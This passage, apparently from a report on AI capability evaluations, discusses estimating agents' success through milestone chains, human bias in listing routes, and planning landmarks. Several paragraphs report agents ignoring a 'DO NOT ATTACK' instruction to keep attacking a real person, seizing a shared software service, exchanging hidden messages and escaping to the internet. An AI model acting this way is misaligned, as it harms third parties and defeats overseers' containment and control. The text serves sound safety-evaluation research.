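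When an evaluation tests skill, closing an unintended route is usually right, because the evaluator wants to see the agent use the intended one. But if the supplied flaw can't be exploited, an agent with no other route will fail regardless of its skill. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, which would also remove one of the conditions that preceded both incidents.

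To support a claim that a model can't do a task, the evaluator should remove shortcuts that exist only in the test, such as a stray answer file, but leave in flaws that real systems share, so that the test stays close to real-world conditions.

Telling the agent not to use a route is a weaker remedy than removing it. *CTFusion* (2026) reports a test in which two older models received an instruction to ignore anything they already knew about an exercise and rely on their own reasoning. They succeeded in 35 of 360 attempts, compared with 49 without the instruction. The drop suggests that some of the original successes came from remembered or published solutions, but with so few successes, the difference could be due to chance. The instruction could not make the models forget anything, so some of the remaining 35 may have had the same source.

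Agents do not always obey such instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the AISI incident in simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received. They added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" and many pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. A malicious user would not give the instruction, so even perfect obedience would not support an inability claim about misuse.

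Closing one unintended route can also lead agents to another. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave each other messages, and they soon reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had trained the research model while an earlier message board was in use, which may have taught the model to look for one. After closing a route, evaluators therefore have to examine new successful runs as carefully as the old ones.

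Some realistic routes are too dangerous to leave open, because agents that try them may harm people outside the test. AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default, and plans finer controls that keep the tests as realistic as possible. Evaluators can instead simulate the outside world, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. Simulations show how often agents try to attack a third party, but not how often the attacks would work. Unless evaluators have other evidence about the success rate, they can claim only that the agent cannot reach the outcome without attacking a third party.

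## How well people list the ways something can happen

An incident reveals an unlisted route only after an agent has tried it. Before then, evaluators depend on experts to choose the milestones, think of other routes and judge whether anything important is missing. Psychologists have studied similar judgments since the 1970s, mostly by asking people why a machine might fail or what might be wrong with a patient. People tend to give too little weight to possibilities that are not on the list they are shown, even in their own field.

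### A fault tree with missing branches

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to analyze how a system can fail. The failure is at the top, and each branch below it is a type of cause. A list of routes to a dangerous outcome has the same structure, because any one branch can be enough to produce the outcome.

In *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper reprinted in 2012, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a fault tree. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. A group of 93 college students saw the full tree, while groups of 29 and 26 each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. All of them estimated how many of every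 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students who fully allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers calculated what that total should be from the answers of the group that saw the full tree. They also ran the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw one of the shortened trees.

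| Group | Branches removed | "Other" in full tree | "Other" in shortened tree | What it should have been | Share of missing probability moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

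Participants shifted most of the probability of the missing branches to the branches still on the tree. In a second study, students who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower probability that a car would fail to start for any reason. An incomplete list can therefore lower people's estimate of the total risk as well as distort how they divide it among the causes.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics did somewhat better. They moved 41% of the missing probability, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree, though the groups of mechanics were small. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject also failed to adjust completely, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

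The mechanics' figures illustrate how this bias could make a correction for missing routes too small. Suppose 44.1% of an agent's successes come by unlisted routes, but a reviewer puts the share at 21.5%. The true success rate is about 1.8 times the rate for the listed routes (1/0.559), but the reviewer would multiply that rate by only about 1.3 (1/0.785).

The experiment is limited as evidence about milestone lists. Nobody checked how often cars fail for each reason, so the results show that people's answers change with the list, but not which answers are right. The participants also judged a list that somebody else had written, much as a reviewer of a safety case does. An expert who writes the list has a different task and might do better or worse.

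### Why people overlook what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. Causes missing from the tree may not come to mind, an availability effect. The labels may be ambiguous, so that people count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. Or people may find the tree credible and assume it includes everything important. Each explanation suggests a different remedy for a list of routes: asking people to think of more routes, defining the existing ones more clearly, or warning reviewers that the list is incomplete. A warning alone may not be enough, since the students in the 1978 study were given one.

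Doctors show the same bias. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16% rather than 31%. Pain in that part of the abdomen is a classic symptom of appendicitis, so the doctors with the short list gave too little weight to a diagnosis they knew about.

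Forgetting is therefore only part of the explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that naming a possibility also draws attention to it and makes it seem more likely. They asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in the hospital, dying within a year of leaving it, living between one and ten years, or living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, although exactly one of the four had to happen. When the only outcomes were surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, medical students' average answers added up to 99%. The excess seems to come from comparing one specific outcome with several unnamed ones.

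A list can also change what people decide to do. In another test by the same researchers, 32% of medical students ordered a brain scan for a patient with a fever and headache when the description named five possible diagnoses. Only 20% did when it named sinusitis alone, although both versions said many diagnoses were possible.

The researchers advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities before comparing them. A reviewer could likewise divide "any other route" into possibilities such as other flaws in the target, stolen credentials and attacks through a supplier. But more detail raises the judged probability whether or not it was too low before. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches.

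Some accidents happened in ways that experts had not considered. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems at once because their control cables ran close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. In both cases, the designers knew the parts well but missed a connection between them. The agents in the OpenAI incident found a similar gap when they used a software installation service to exchange messages.

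### Judging chains and judging alternatives

Even with a complete list, people have trouble combining the probabilities. A chain of milestones is a conjunction, which happens only if every part happens, while a set of alternative routes is a disjunction, which happens if at least one part does. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel studied both in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by asking people to choose between two gambles.

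Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe how people chose between pairs of gambles. One gamble was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red (probability 0.50). Another was to draw red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag with 90% red marbles (0.9⁷, or about 0.48). The third was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles (1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52). Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven tries, choosing the less likely event both times.

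Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little. People overestimate conjunctions, such as seven reds in a row, because they start from 90% and don't come down far enough. They underestimate disjunctions, such as at least one red in seven tries, because they start from 10% and don't go up far enough. The probabilities in the experiment were so close together that the choices show the direction of the errors but little about their size.

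Anchoring can produce large errors in other calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 512 when the numbers were in ascending order and 2,250 when they were in descending order.

The two biases push a forecast of an agent's success in opposite directions. Experts tend to overestimate the probability of a whole chain of milestones when they judge it by intuition, and to underestimate the combined probability of many small alternatives. Suppose a task has a four-milestone chain with a success rate of 0.3 at each stage, and ten other independent routes that each work with probability 0.002. The chain's probability is about 0.8%, the combined probability of the other routes is about 2%, and the true total is about 2.8%. An expert might guess 2% for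 the chain and 0.5% for the other routes, for a total of 2.5%, which is nearly right because the errors offset each other.

If the expert then measures the four stages and multiplies the results, the chain term falls to its correct value of 0.8%, but the guess for the other routes stays at 0.5%. The total is now 1.3%, less than half the true rate, because multiplying corrects the bias that made the estimate too high but not the one that makes it too low.

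### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who multiply judged probabilities can also greatly underestimate the probability of the chain itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, calls this *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a probability of 50%, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed the first four stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote. His chance on prediction markets was then 74%, while Silver's numbers for the last two stages implied 25%.

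Yudkowsky lists three errors that tend to occur in such forecasts:

- Forecasters multiply the probability of each stage as it looks today, when they need its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing one.
- They overlook other ways to reach a stage, so they treat some optional stages as required.
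- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% cannot give an outcome with 20 stages more than about 12%.

Ignoring earlier stages can cause a large error. If a bag is equally likely to contain only red marbles or only white ones, the chance of drawing ten reds in a row is one half, because after one red the rest are certain. Someone who gives each draw a probability of 0.5 and multiplies gets about one in 1,000.

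Yudkowsky says that overlooked alternatives don't appear to have been critical to Silver's forecast, although he has often seen them matter elsewhere. The conditional probabilities for the later stages seem to have been a bigger problem. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the markets' 74% for the remaining stages combined, the product would have been about 4.6%, which is three times his original product but still makes the nomination unlikely. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable, and one surprising result isn't enough to tell how often the method fails.

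His harshest criticism is of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout. He had also considered alternatives but saw only one main path, scanning the frozen brain and running it as a computer simulation. He thought reviving the body itself had less than a 0.1% chance of success because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are so toxic.

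Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages succeeding and then judge the next one properly. He also admitted that the first version of his estimate had a problem, because its several catch-all categories of failure added up to 75%. People made the opposite mistake with the car, giving a single catch-all category too little probability.

Kaufman still thinks the method is useful because it makes people think through the steps. As evidence, he says businesses often use it to predict how many potential customers will complete a series of steps, and that it works much better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's post says top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method "all the time". Neither Kaufman nor the commenter gives figures comparing it with other methods.

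Overlooked alternatives matter more when the outcome often happens without the listed stages. A candidate can sometimes win a nomination without a majority of delegates before the convention, but this is rare, so a forecast that leaves it out loses little accuracy. For many forecasts of large events, one can reasonably argue that critics overrate alternatives and that badly judged conditional probabilities cause most of the error. Alternatives often matter more in agent tasks. In ExploitGym, more than a third of the captured flags came from something other than the supplied flaw.

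Looking for alternatives can lead to the reverse error. The chance that every route fails is a product of the individual chances of failure, so slightly underestimating each one leads to overestimating the chance that at least one route works. If a reviewer lists 100 independent routes and won't give any of them less than 1%, the chance that at least one works comes to at least 63%, even if nearly all the routes are hopeless. The physicians' probabilities for four outcomes totaled 164%, which shows that people do inflate possibilities they judge one at a time. In an inability argument, this error makes a system look more dangerous than it is. That is safer than the opposite mistake, but it could lead a developer to abandon a sound argument. The inflation also doesn't reliably make up for routes missing from the list, since its size doesn't depend on how many are missing.

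### Judged and measured stage rates

The dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy is about probabilities that people estimate by judgment. Evaluators using the milestone method measure these probabilities instead, which removes much of the difficulty with conditional ones. They can start an agent from a state where the earlier milestones are already complete and record how often it reaches the next one. The measured rate can still be distorted if that starting state is unrepresentative.

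Given enough runs, measured rates also don't depend on anyone's willingness to give extreme numbers. With few runs, a Bayesian calculation can similarly keep estimates away from 0 and 1. Suppose an evaluator initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten passes in ten runs, the average estimate for that stage is 11/12, or about 92%. If an agent does this at each of ten stages, its overall estimate is (11/12)¹⁰, or about 42%. If it instead passes 100 out of 100 runs at each stage, the overall estimate is about 91%.

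Missing routes remain a problem however many runs the evaluator makes. Kaufman's business example largely avoids this problem. An online shop can measure how many visitors complete each step, and because it built the website, it can make sure nobody buys anything without going through the checkout. An evaluator who sets a task on real software can also measure the steps, but usually can't close off every other way to the goal.

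Reviewers therefore still have to judge how much the list leaves out, and a milestone estimate gives them little help. The students in the car experiment had a branch for "all other problems" to fill in, but a table of measured stage rates usually has no equivalent row.

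## Milestones that every route must pass, and how to find them

If every route to the goal passes the listed milestones in the listed order, a table of stage rates doesn't need a row for "all other routes". Some tasks have milestones like this, and computer scientists have developed ways to find them.

The first step is to draw the task as a graph. Each node is a state, and an arrow leads from one state to another if the agent can get there in one step. A route is a path along the arrows from the start to the goal. In the file example, one route goes through "has the password" and "has logged in", and another through "has found the backup copy".

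A dominator is a node that lies on every path from the start to the goal. If deleting a node leaves no path from the start to the goal, that node is a dominator. Deleting "has the password" leaves the path through the backups, so that node is not a dominator.

A cut is a set of nodes such that every path from the start to the goal passes through at least one of them. Here, "has the password" and "has found the backup copy" together form a cut. Neither state is necessary on its own, but every route needs at least one of them, so "has the password or the copy" is a necessary milestone. A dominator is a cut with a single node. If a task has ten routes with no intermediate states in common, any cut between the start and the goal needs at least ten nodes.

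### When multiplying leaves nothing out

Suppose every milestone is a dominator or a full cut, and every path passes the milestones in the listed order. Then every run that reaches the goal passes all the milestones in order. By the chain rule, the probability of reaching the goal is therefore the product of the stage rates. The share f of successes that follow the chain is 1 for every agent.

If some path skips a milestone, the product omits every success along that path. If a particular agent never takes that path, f is still 1, but the evaluator needs evidence that the agent never does, and the next model may behave differently.

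The order of the milestones needs a separate check, because most milestones are facts that hold in many different states, so runs can reach them in different orders. In the "Build product" task, even if the recipe-service account and Flask are both necessary, a chain that lists the account first leaves out every run that installs Flask first. The evaluator can fix this by changing the milestones to "has at least one of the two" and "has both", which every route passes in that order.

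An evaluator who is sure of only two out of six milestones can drop the other four. The product of the stage probabilities stays exact as long as the last stage runs to the goal and counts any way of reaching it. If the last stage is too hard to test, the evaluator can leave it out and still have an upper bound, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

No route can skip a level in multilevel splitting because the method requires nested events, each contained in the one before, ending with the rare event (*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time*, 2021).

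Evaluators can turn any list of milestones into nested events by counting a stage as passed if the run has reached the goal or has passed that milestone and all earlier ones. A run that opens the backup copy then passes every stage. This removes the single-path error on average, but it doesn't make the unlisted route easier to observe. In the earlier example, a shortcut gave the agent a 1% chance of success per run. A first stage of 100 runs would contain one such success on average, and none 37% of the time. If the shortcut worked once in 10,000 runs, the evaluator would almost certainly miss it. Necessary milestones help when success is rare because no successful run can skip them.

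### Landmarks in automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A planning task lists the facts that can be true or false and, for each action, which facts it requires, which it makes true and which it makes false. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann introduced the idea in 2001, and *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) developed it in detail.

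*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) illustrates landmarks with a delivery. A truck can carry a box around one city, but only a plane can take it to the next, so "the box is at the airport" and "the box is in the plane" are both landmarks. If there are two planes, neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, but "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is. Planning researchers call this a disjunctive landmark, and it is a cut with two alternatives.

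Finding dominators is fast on a graph that fits in a computer's memory. Planning tasks rarely produce graphs that small, because 30 facts that can each be true or false already allow more than a billion states. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with problem size, and no known method solves every case quickly. Deciding whether one fact must come before another is equally hard.

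Landmarks are hard to identify because every alternative route must be ruled out. If we add to any planning task an easy route to the goal that goes through a new fact, that fact is a landmark exactly when the original task had no plan. An evaluator who calls a milestone necessary is therefore claiming that no agent can reach the goal without it, which is a broader claim of inability than the original argument made about a single agent.

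### Testing a milestone by removing it

Planners use faster methods that can miss some landmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues' program works backward from the goal. It finds the earliest actions that could achieve the goal, takes the facts that all of them require as candidate landmarks, and repeats the process for each candidate.

This can produce false candidates, as their example of a road map shows. A traveler can get from city A to city D by the shortest route, through E, or by a longer one, through B and C. Because the program checks only the earliest way to arrive, it proposes "is at E" as a landmark. An expert who writes milestones from the quickest solution they know can make the same mistake.

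The program then tests each candidate by deleting every action that achieves it and checking whether the goal can still be reached. For E, the road through B and C remains, so the program discards it. To keep the test fast, the program assumes that actions never undo anything, which makes the task easier. If the goal can't be reached even in this easier version, the candidate is certainly a landmark. Otherwise the program discards it, although it may be a landmark in the real task.

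For an upper bound, it is better to discard a necessary milestone than to keep an unnecessary one, which can make the estimate too low. Discarding a necessary milestone only makes the estimate less precise.

The check covers the landmarks but not their order, so false orders can remain. They do little harm in planning because the order only guides the planner. But a milestone product enforces the order by leaving out every run that departs from it.

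The product requires a natural ordering, which *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) defines as one where the first fact is true at some earlier time in every plan that makes the second true. Planners also use "reasonable" orderings, which save effort but are not compulsory. In the delivery task, loading the box before driving to the airport is reasonable, but the truck could drive there first and come back for the box. Experts' lists probably contain many such orderings. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, strictly following the reasonable orderings in the Towers of Hanoi would rule out every solution.

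Disjunctive landmarks are harder to find because there are many candidates. If ten actions could achieve a landmark and each requires three facts, choosing one fact from each action gives up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible disjunctions. Richter and Westphal therefore keep only sets of at most four facts, all of the same type, such as the box being in one plane or another. This rule would exclude the cut in the file example, because a password and a backup copy are different types of fact. Routes into a computer system also often depend on different types of fact.

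Any proof that a milestone is necessary also depends on the description of the task. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) covers descriptions in which some effects of actions are uncertain. It distinguishes "definite" landmarks, which come from known effects, from "possible" ones. But someone still has to list the uncertain effects. An action missing from the description can open a route around a definite landmark, and people who list the ways something can happen tend to leave some out.

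### Two machines and one cut

Suppose a company keeps a file on two machines, and every route to either one starts with a foothold on the network. The agent gets that foothold in 20% of runs. From there, it has a 10% chance of reaching the first machine, where it gets the file 50% of the time, and a 5% chance of reaching the second, where it gets the file 80% of the time. No run reaches both machines, and there is no other way to get the file.

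| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain through the first machine only | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Sum of both routes (the true rate) | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.018 |
| Cut "either machine", last stage tested from the first | 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Cut "either machine", last stage tested from the second | 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.8 | 0.024 |

An expert who thought only of the first machine would estimate a success rate of 0.010, and the true rate is 1.8 times that. The foothold is a dominator, and "has reached either machine" is a cut. The agent reaches the cut in 15% of the runs that have a foothold. Its success rate from there depends on which machine it has reached, so using the higher rate, 0.8, for both gives an upper bound of 0.024, a third above the true rate.

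This bound holds even if the evaluator doesn't know how often the agent reaches each machine. If another model always chose the second machine but still reached it in only 15% of runs with a foothold, its success rate would be exactly 0.024.

The bound can also hold when a run can reach both machines. Adding 0.1 and 0.05 then counts some runs twice, which can only raise the bound. But the last stage has to start when the agent reaches its first machine and count every later success, including one through the other machine. An evaluator who stopped the run as soon as the agent left the first machine would measure too low a rate.

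In the example, the foothold alone limits the success rate to 0.2. The cut lowers that limit to 0.03, and testing the last stage lowers it to 0.024.

### What a cut costs

To use a cut, the evaluator needs a prepared state for each way of meeting it. If there are ten ways and the evaluator makes 100 runs from each, that stage takes 1,000 runs. At AISI's average of $10 per run, it costs about $10,000, compared with about $1,000 for a single state. Leaving out a state to save money can be the worse choice, because the estimate can then be too low. In the example, testing only from the first machine gives 0.015, which is below the true rate even though the cut is valid.

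The most favorable starting point sets the bound, even if the agent rarely reaches it. Suppose the agent can also reach a third machine, with probability 0.001, and then always gets the file. The true rate barely changes, from 0.018 to 0.0182, but the bound rises from 0.024 to about 0.030 (0.2 × 0.151 × 1). The excess multiplies over several stages. If, at each of four stages, the agent succeeds a third more often from the best prepared state than from the average one, the final bound is about 3.2 times too high.

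An evaluator who knows how often the agent reaches each machine can avoid this by calculating each route separately and adding the results, which gives the exact rate in the example. The evaluator can also continue from the agent's own arrivals. In *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016), each level has several entry points, and the algorithm copies the simulated particles wherever they arrive, so the entry points appear in their natural proportions. In the two-machine example, about two arrivals in three would be at the first machine, so the average success rate after the cut would be 0.6, and the estimate would be 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.018. This method is right on average, but a small sample can easily miss an entry point as rare as the third machine.

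"Has reached the first machine" also covers many different situations. The agent may have an ordinary account or full control, it may have plenty of budget or very little, and it may or may not have set off an alarm. In a graph detailed enough to distinguish these situations, almost every milestone is a cut made of many states.

Evaluators can't test every state an agent might reach by itself. They can instead start it from a state that should be at least as good as any of those, with full control of the machine, an unused budget and no alarm raised. The resulting success rate is an upper limit only if the agent does best from that state. Shao and colleagues found that a hint made one model less successful, so more help doesn't always raise success.

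Defining a milestone more broadly also involves a trade-off. "Can read the file in some form" is more likely to be necessary than "has logged in to the file server", but there are more ways to meet it. If a milestone is so broad that reaching it amounts to reaching the goal, the evaluator is back to doing end-to-end runs.

### Why appearing in most plans is not enough

Kim and Sridharan (2024) note in *Relevance Score* that when a task has many routes, its only single-fact landmarks may be facts that are already true at the start or that belong to the goal, which aren't useful. They instead score each fact by how likely it is to appear in a plan built by an imaginary agent. For each fact it needs, the agent chooses at random among the actions that would achieve it. A fact that appears in every such plan is a landmark and scores 1, while one that appears in two-thirds of them scores 2/3.

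This score guided a planner substantially better than landmarks did on problems without useful landmarks, but landmarks worked better on problems that had them. The planner uses a high score only to decide where to look first, so a misleading one wastes some time. Treating a score of 2/3 as 1 when multiplying milestone probabilities would leave out real routes.

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to judge agents' work. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the instructions, the list of available tools and some information about the starting state. It then writes several candidate graphs of milestones, with a target of six in the experiments. The prompt calls for only milestones that every valid solution must reach, and the model judges which ones those are. A program discards graphs with errors such as nonexistent tools or circular orders, then keeps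 each milestone that appears in more than half of the remaining graphs. It also chooses the order by majority.

Suppose five candidate graphs pass these checks and all describe plans that would work. If a milestone appears in only three of them, DynSTEER keeps it, even though the agent could succeed without it by following either of the other two plans.

Requiring all six plans to include a milestone would be stricter, but it still wouldn't show that every route must pass it. Suppose 10% of the plans the model might write bypass a milestone, and the six plans are independent. The chance that all six include the milestone is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, compared with about a 98% chance of keeping it under the majority rule. The model may also be unable to generate some routes that the tested agent would find, and writing more plans with the same model wouldn't solve that.

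Shi and colleagues compared their generated graphs with ones that experts had drawn for ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. The experts' graphs contained 84.0% of the tool operations in the generated graphs, and the generated graphs contained 81.9% of those in the experts' graphs, giving a combined score of 82.9%. The similarity in overall structure was 0.789, where 1 is a perfect match.

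The 84.0% matters more for an upper bound, because extra milestones undermine the bound more than missing ones do. If each milestone had an independent 84% chance of being on the experts' list, all four milestones in a chain would be on it only about half the time. Even a perfect match would show only that the model lists the same milestones as the experts, whose own lists may omit routes.

DynSTEER can also stop a run early, which creates another problem for estimating success. It credits a milestone only after the agent has passed the earlier ones, and it can end a run after 16 observations without progress. An agent that skips an unnecessary milestone may therefore appear stuck while it is on its way to the goal. Another rule stops runs with low scores for the quality of their work. In one published case, this rule would have stopped an agent partway through setting a reminder, although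 the agent eventually passed all the benchmark's milestones for a full score after making four faulty tool calls.

These choices suit the method's purpose, which is to assess the quality of an agent's work and avoid wasting computation. On ToolSandbox, DynSTEER separated the models' scores more clearly than an evaluation of whole runs did, and its stopping rules would have saved 17.7% of the steps. A wrong milestone makes some scores less fair in that setting, but in an inability argument it can hide the route that makes the argument false.

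### Graphs made from human demonstrations

Researchers can also build a graph from people's solutions. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 smartphone tasks from older adults in China. They tested 119 of these offline, partly to avoid handling private information and real payments. People carried out each task on a phone in several ways while the researchers recorded the screens and actions. The researchers merged matching screens into nodes and turned the actions into arrows.

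Merging can produce routes nobody demonstrated from start to finish. If three people take different paths to the same screen and different paths onward from it, the graph contains nine routes. But every arrow comes from an action a person took. In the offline test, each of the agent's actions must match a recorded arrow, so an agent that opens the right page from an unrecorded menu fails.

Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 70.0% of the 130 tasks that Zhan and colleagues ran on live apps, but on only 27.7% of the offline tasks. The researchers suggest that strict matching may explain part of the gap, since agents on live apps can recover by another path. The two sets contain different tasks and apps, so the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from strict matching.

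A screen that is on every recorded path is a dominator of the recorded graph. In the real app, a notification or a saved link might bypass it. More demonstrations can reveal a bypass, but they can't prove that none exists.

### Exhaustive search in a closed world

A search can prove that a milestone is necessary if the evaluator controls every possible action. *DetourBench* (2026) contains 25 tasks of this kind, in which an agent reads linked records and then makes a decision, such as choosing a freight dispatch plan. The rules specify which records and credentials each action requires. A program searches the possible states in order of distance from the start until it reaches the goal, which proves how many actions the shortest solution takes.

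The researchers then ran the deletion test on every node of the shortest solutions. Of the 314 nodes, 309 were dominators, meaning that deleting any one of them put the goal out of reach. None of the other five was necessary, because each had a substitute. Three of those five were among the 11 actions in a provably shortest solution to one task, refilling an opioid prescription. Deleting one of the three lengthened the shortest solution to 13 actions, and deleting either of the others left it at 11.

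The share of dominators is high because the tasks are designed to require agents to read the relevant records before deciding. *DetourBench* cautions that the deletion test doesn't show whether a record's content matters to the decision. On four of the tasks, the researchers also changed key facts and confirmed that the correct decision changed as expected.

Even 309 dominators don't make a safe chain if the agent can reach them in different orders. In the freight task, the agent must read ten particular records before a review, and it can switch between groups of records as it goes. Multiplying stage probabilities in the order of one shortest solution would leave out runs that read the same records in another order. Milestones such as "has read five of the ten" would avoid this. But if the agent could read the records in any order, it could have read any of 252 different sets of five, each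 a possible starting point for the next stage.

Even the largest search generated only 13,541 states and took about a quarter of a second. But the tasks are small, with at most 62 nodes, and the rules exclude most combinations. Without such rules, 62 records that the agent may or may not have read would allow about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ states. *DetourBench* warns that its timings don't carry over to much larger graphs.

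The proof from an exhaustive search covers only the actions in the rules, and an agent working with real software may find others. This, rather than the size of the search, is the main obstacle to using the method on dangerous tasks. In the OpenAI incident, agents exchanged messages through a service meant for installing software and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. A search of the intended rules would have found neither route. Exhaustive search is therefore suited to tasks where the program running the test accepts only a fixed set of actions, and to parts of a larger task that the evaluator can isolate in the same way.

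On an open task, evaluators can still apply the deletion test to a milestone by blocking it. For example, they could invalidate every password on the network and then give the agent the whole task. If the agent gets the file anyway, having a valid password is not a necessary milestone. If it fails, there may still be a route that this agent didn't find in its runs.

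## Bounding the chance of success by routes nobody listed

An evaluator who can't show that every route passes the listed milestones needs another way to bound how often an agent succeeds by unlisted routes. The most detailed published bounds for milestone tests assume there are no such routes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every run at every stage, a record they call a clean sheet.

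### What forty failures can certify

Suppose an agent fails all 40 of its end-to-end runs. Its success rate could still be as high as 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence, because an agent with that rate would fail all 40 runs about one time in 40. Suppose instead that the evaluator makes ten runs at each of four stages, and the agent fails them all. All four stages could still have a success rate of 8.8%, but the chain's success rate would then be only 0.0881⁴, or about one in 16,600. No other combination of stage rates that fits the record gives a higher product. Splitting the 40 failed runs across four stages therefore makes the bound about 1,460 times lower.

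The gain depends on the single-path assumption and the transport assumption, which the staged tests don't check. Here, the transport assumption is that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its rate from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the run. Without it, an evaluator may learn no more from 40 failures spread over the stages than from 40 failures on the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take this point from work by Bishop and Povyakalo on machines that fail only when all their parts fail.

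This example uses the "Implement paper" record described earlier. Phuong and colleagues, who made the runs, used a Bayesian calculation and reported a bound below one in 2,700 for a single complete trial, so their figure isn't directly comparable with one in 16,600. Neither figure covers the other routes that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn may exist.

The reanalysis also shows that the risk depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports a total risk of at most 1% over 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record supports the same limit over only ten attempts. When success is rare and each milestone has success rate p, the risk over B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ in the first case and (Bp)⁴/24 in the second. Doubling the number of attempts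 therefore doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by 16. An attacker who still has a stolen password after a failed login is closer to the second case.

### Adding a bound for the other routes

To repair the milestone bound, an evaluator can add a separate limit for off-chain success:

P(success) ≤ upper bound on success through the chain + upper bound on off-chain success

If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, the sum holds with at least 95% confidence, however the two depend on each other.

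End-to-end runs graded by outcome can provide evidence for the second bound. If the agent's success rate is p, it fails all n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so if all n runs fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%.

But an agent that fails an end-to-end run has failed by every route, including the chain. The 300 failures therefore limit the total success rate to 1%, and adding a chain bound of 0.006% only raises that limit slightly. Lowering the off-chain bound to match the chain bound would take about 50,000 failed runs, or around $500,000 at AISI's average price, and that many runs would make the stages unnecessary.

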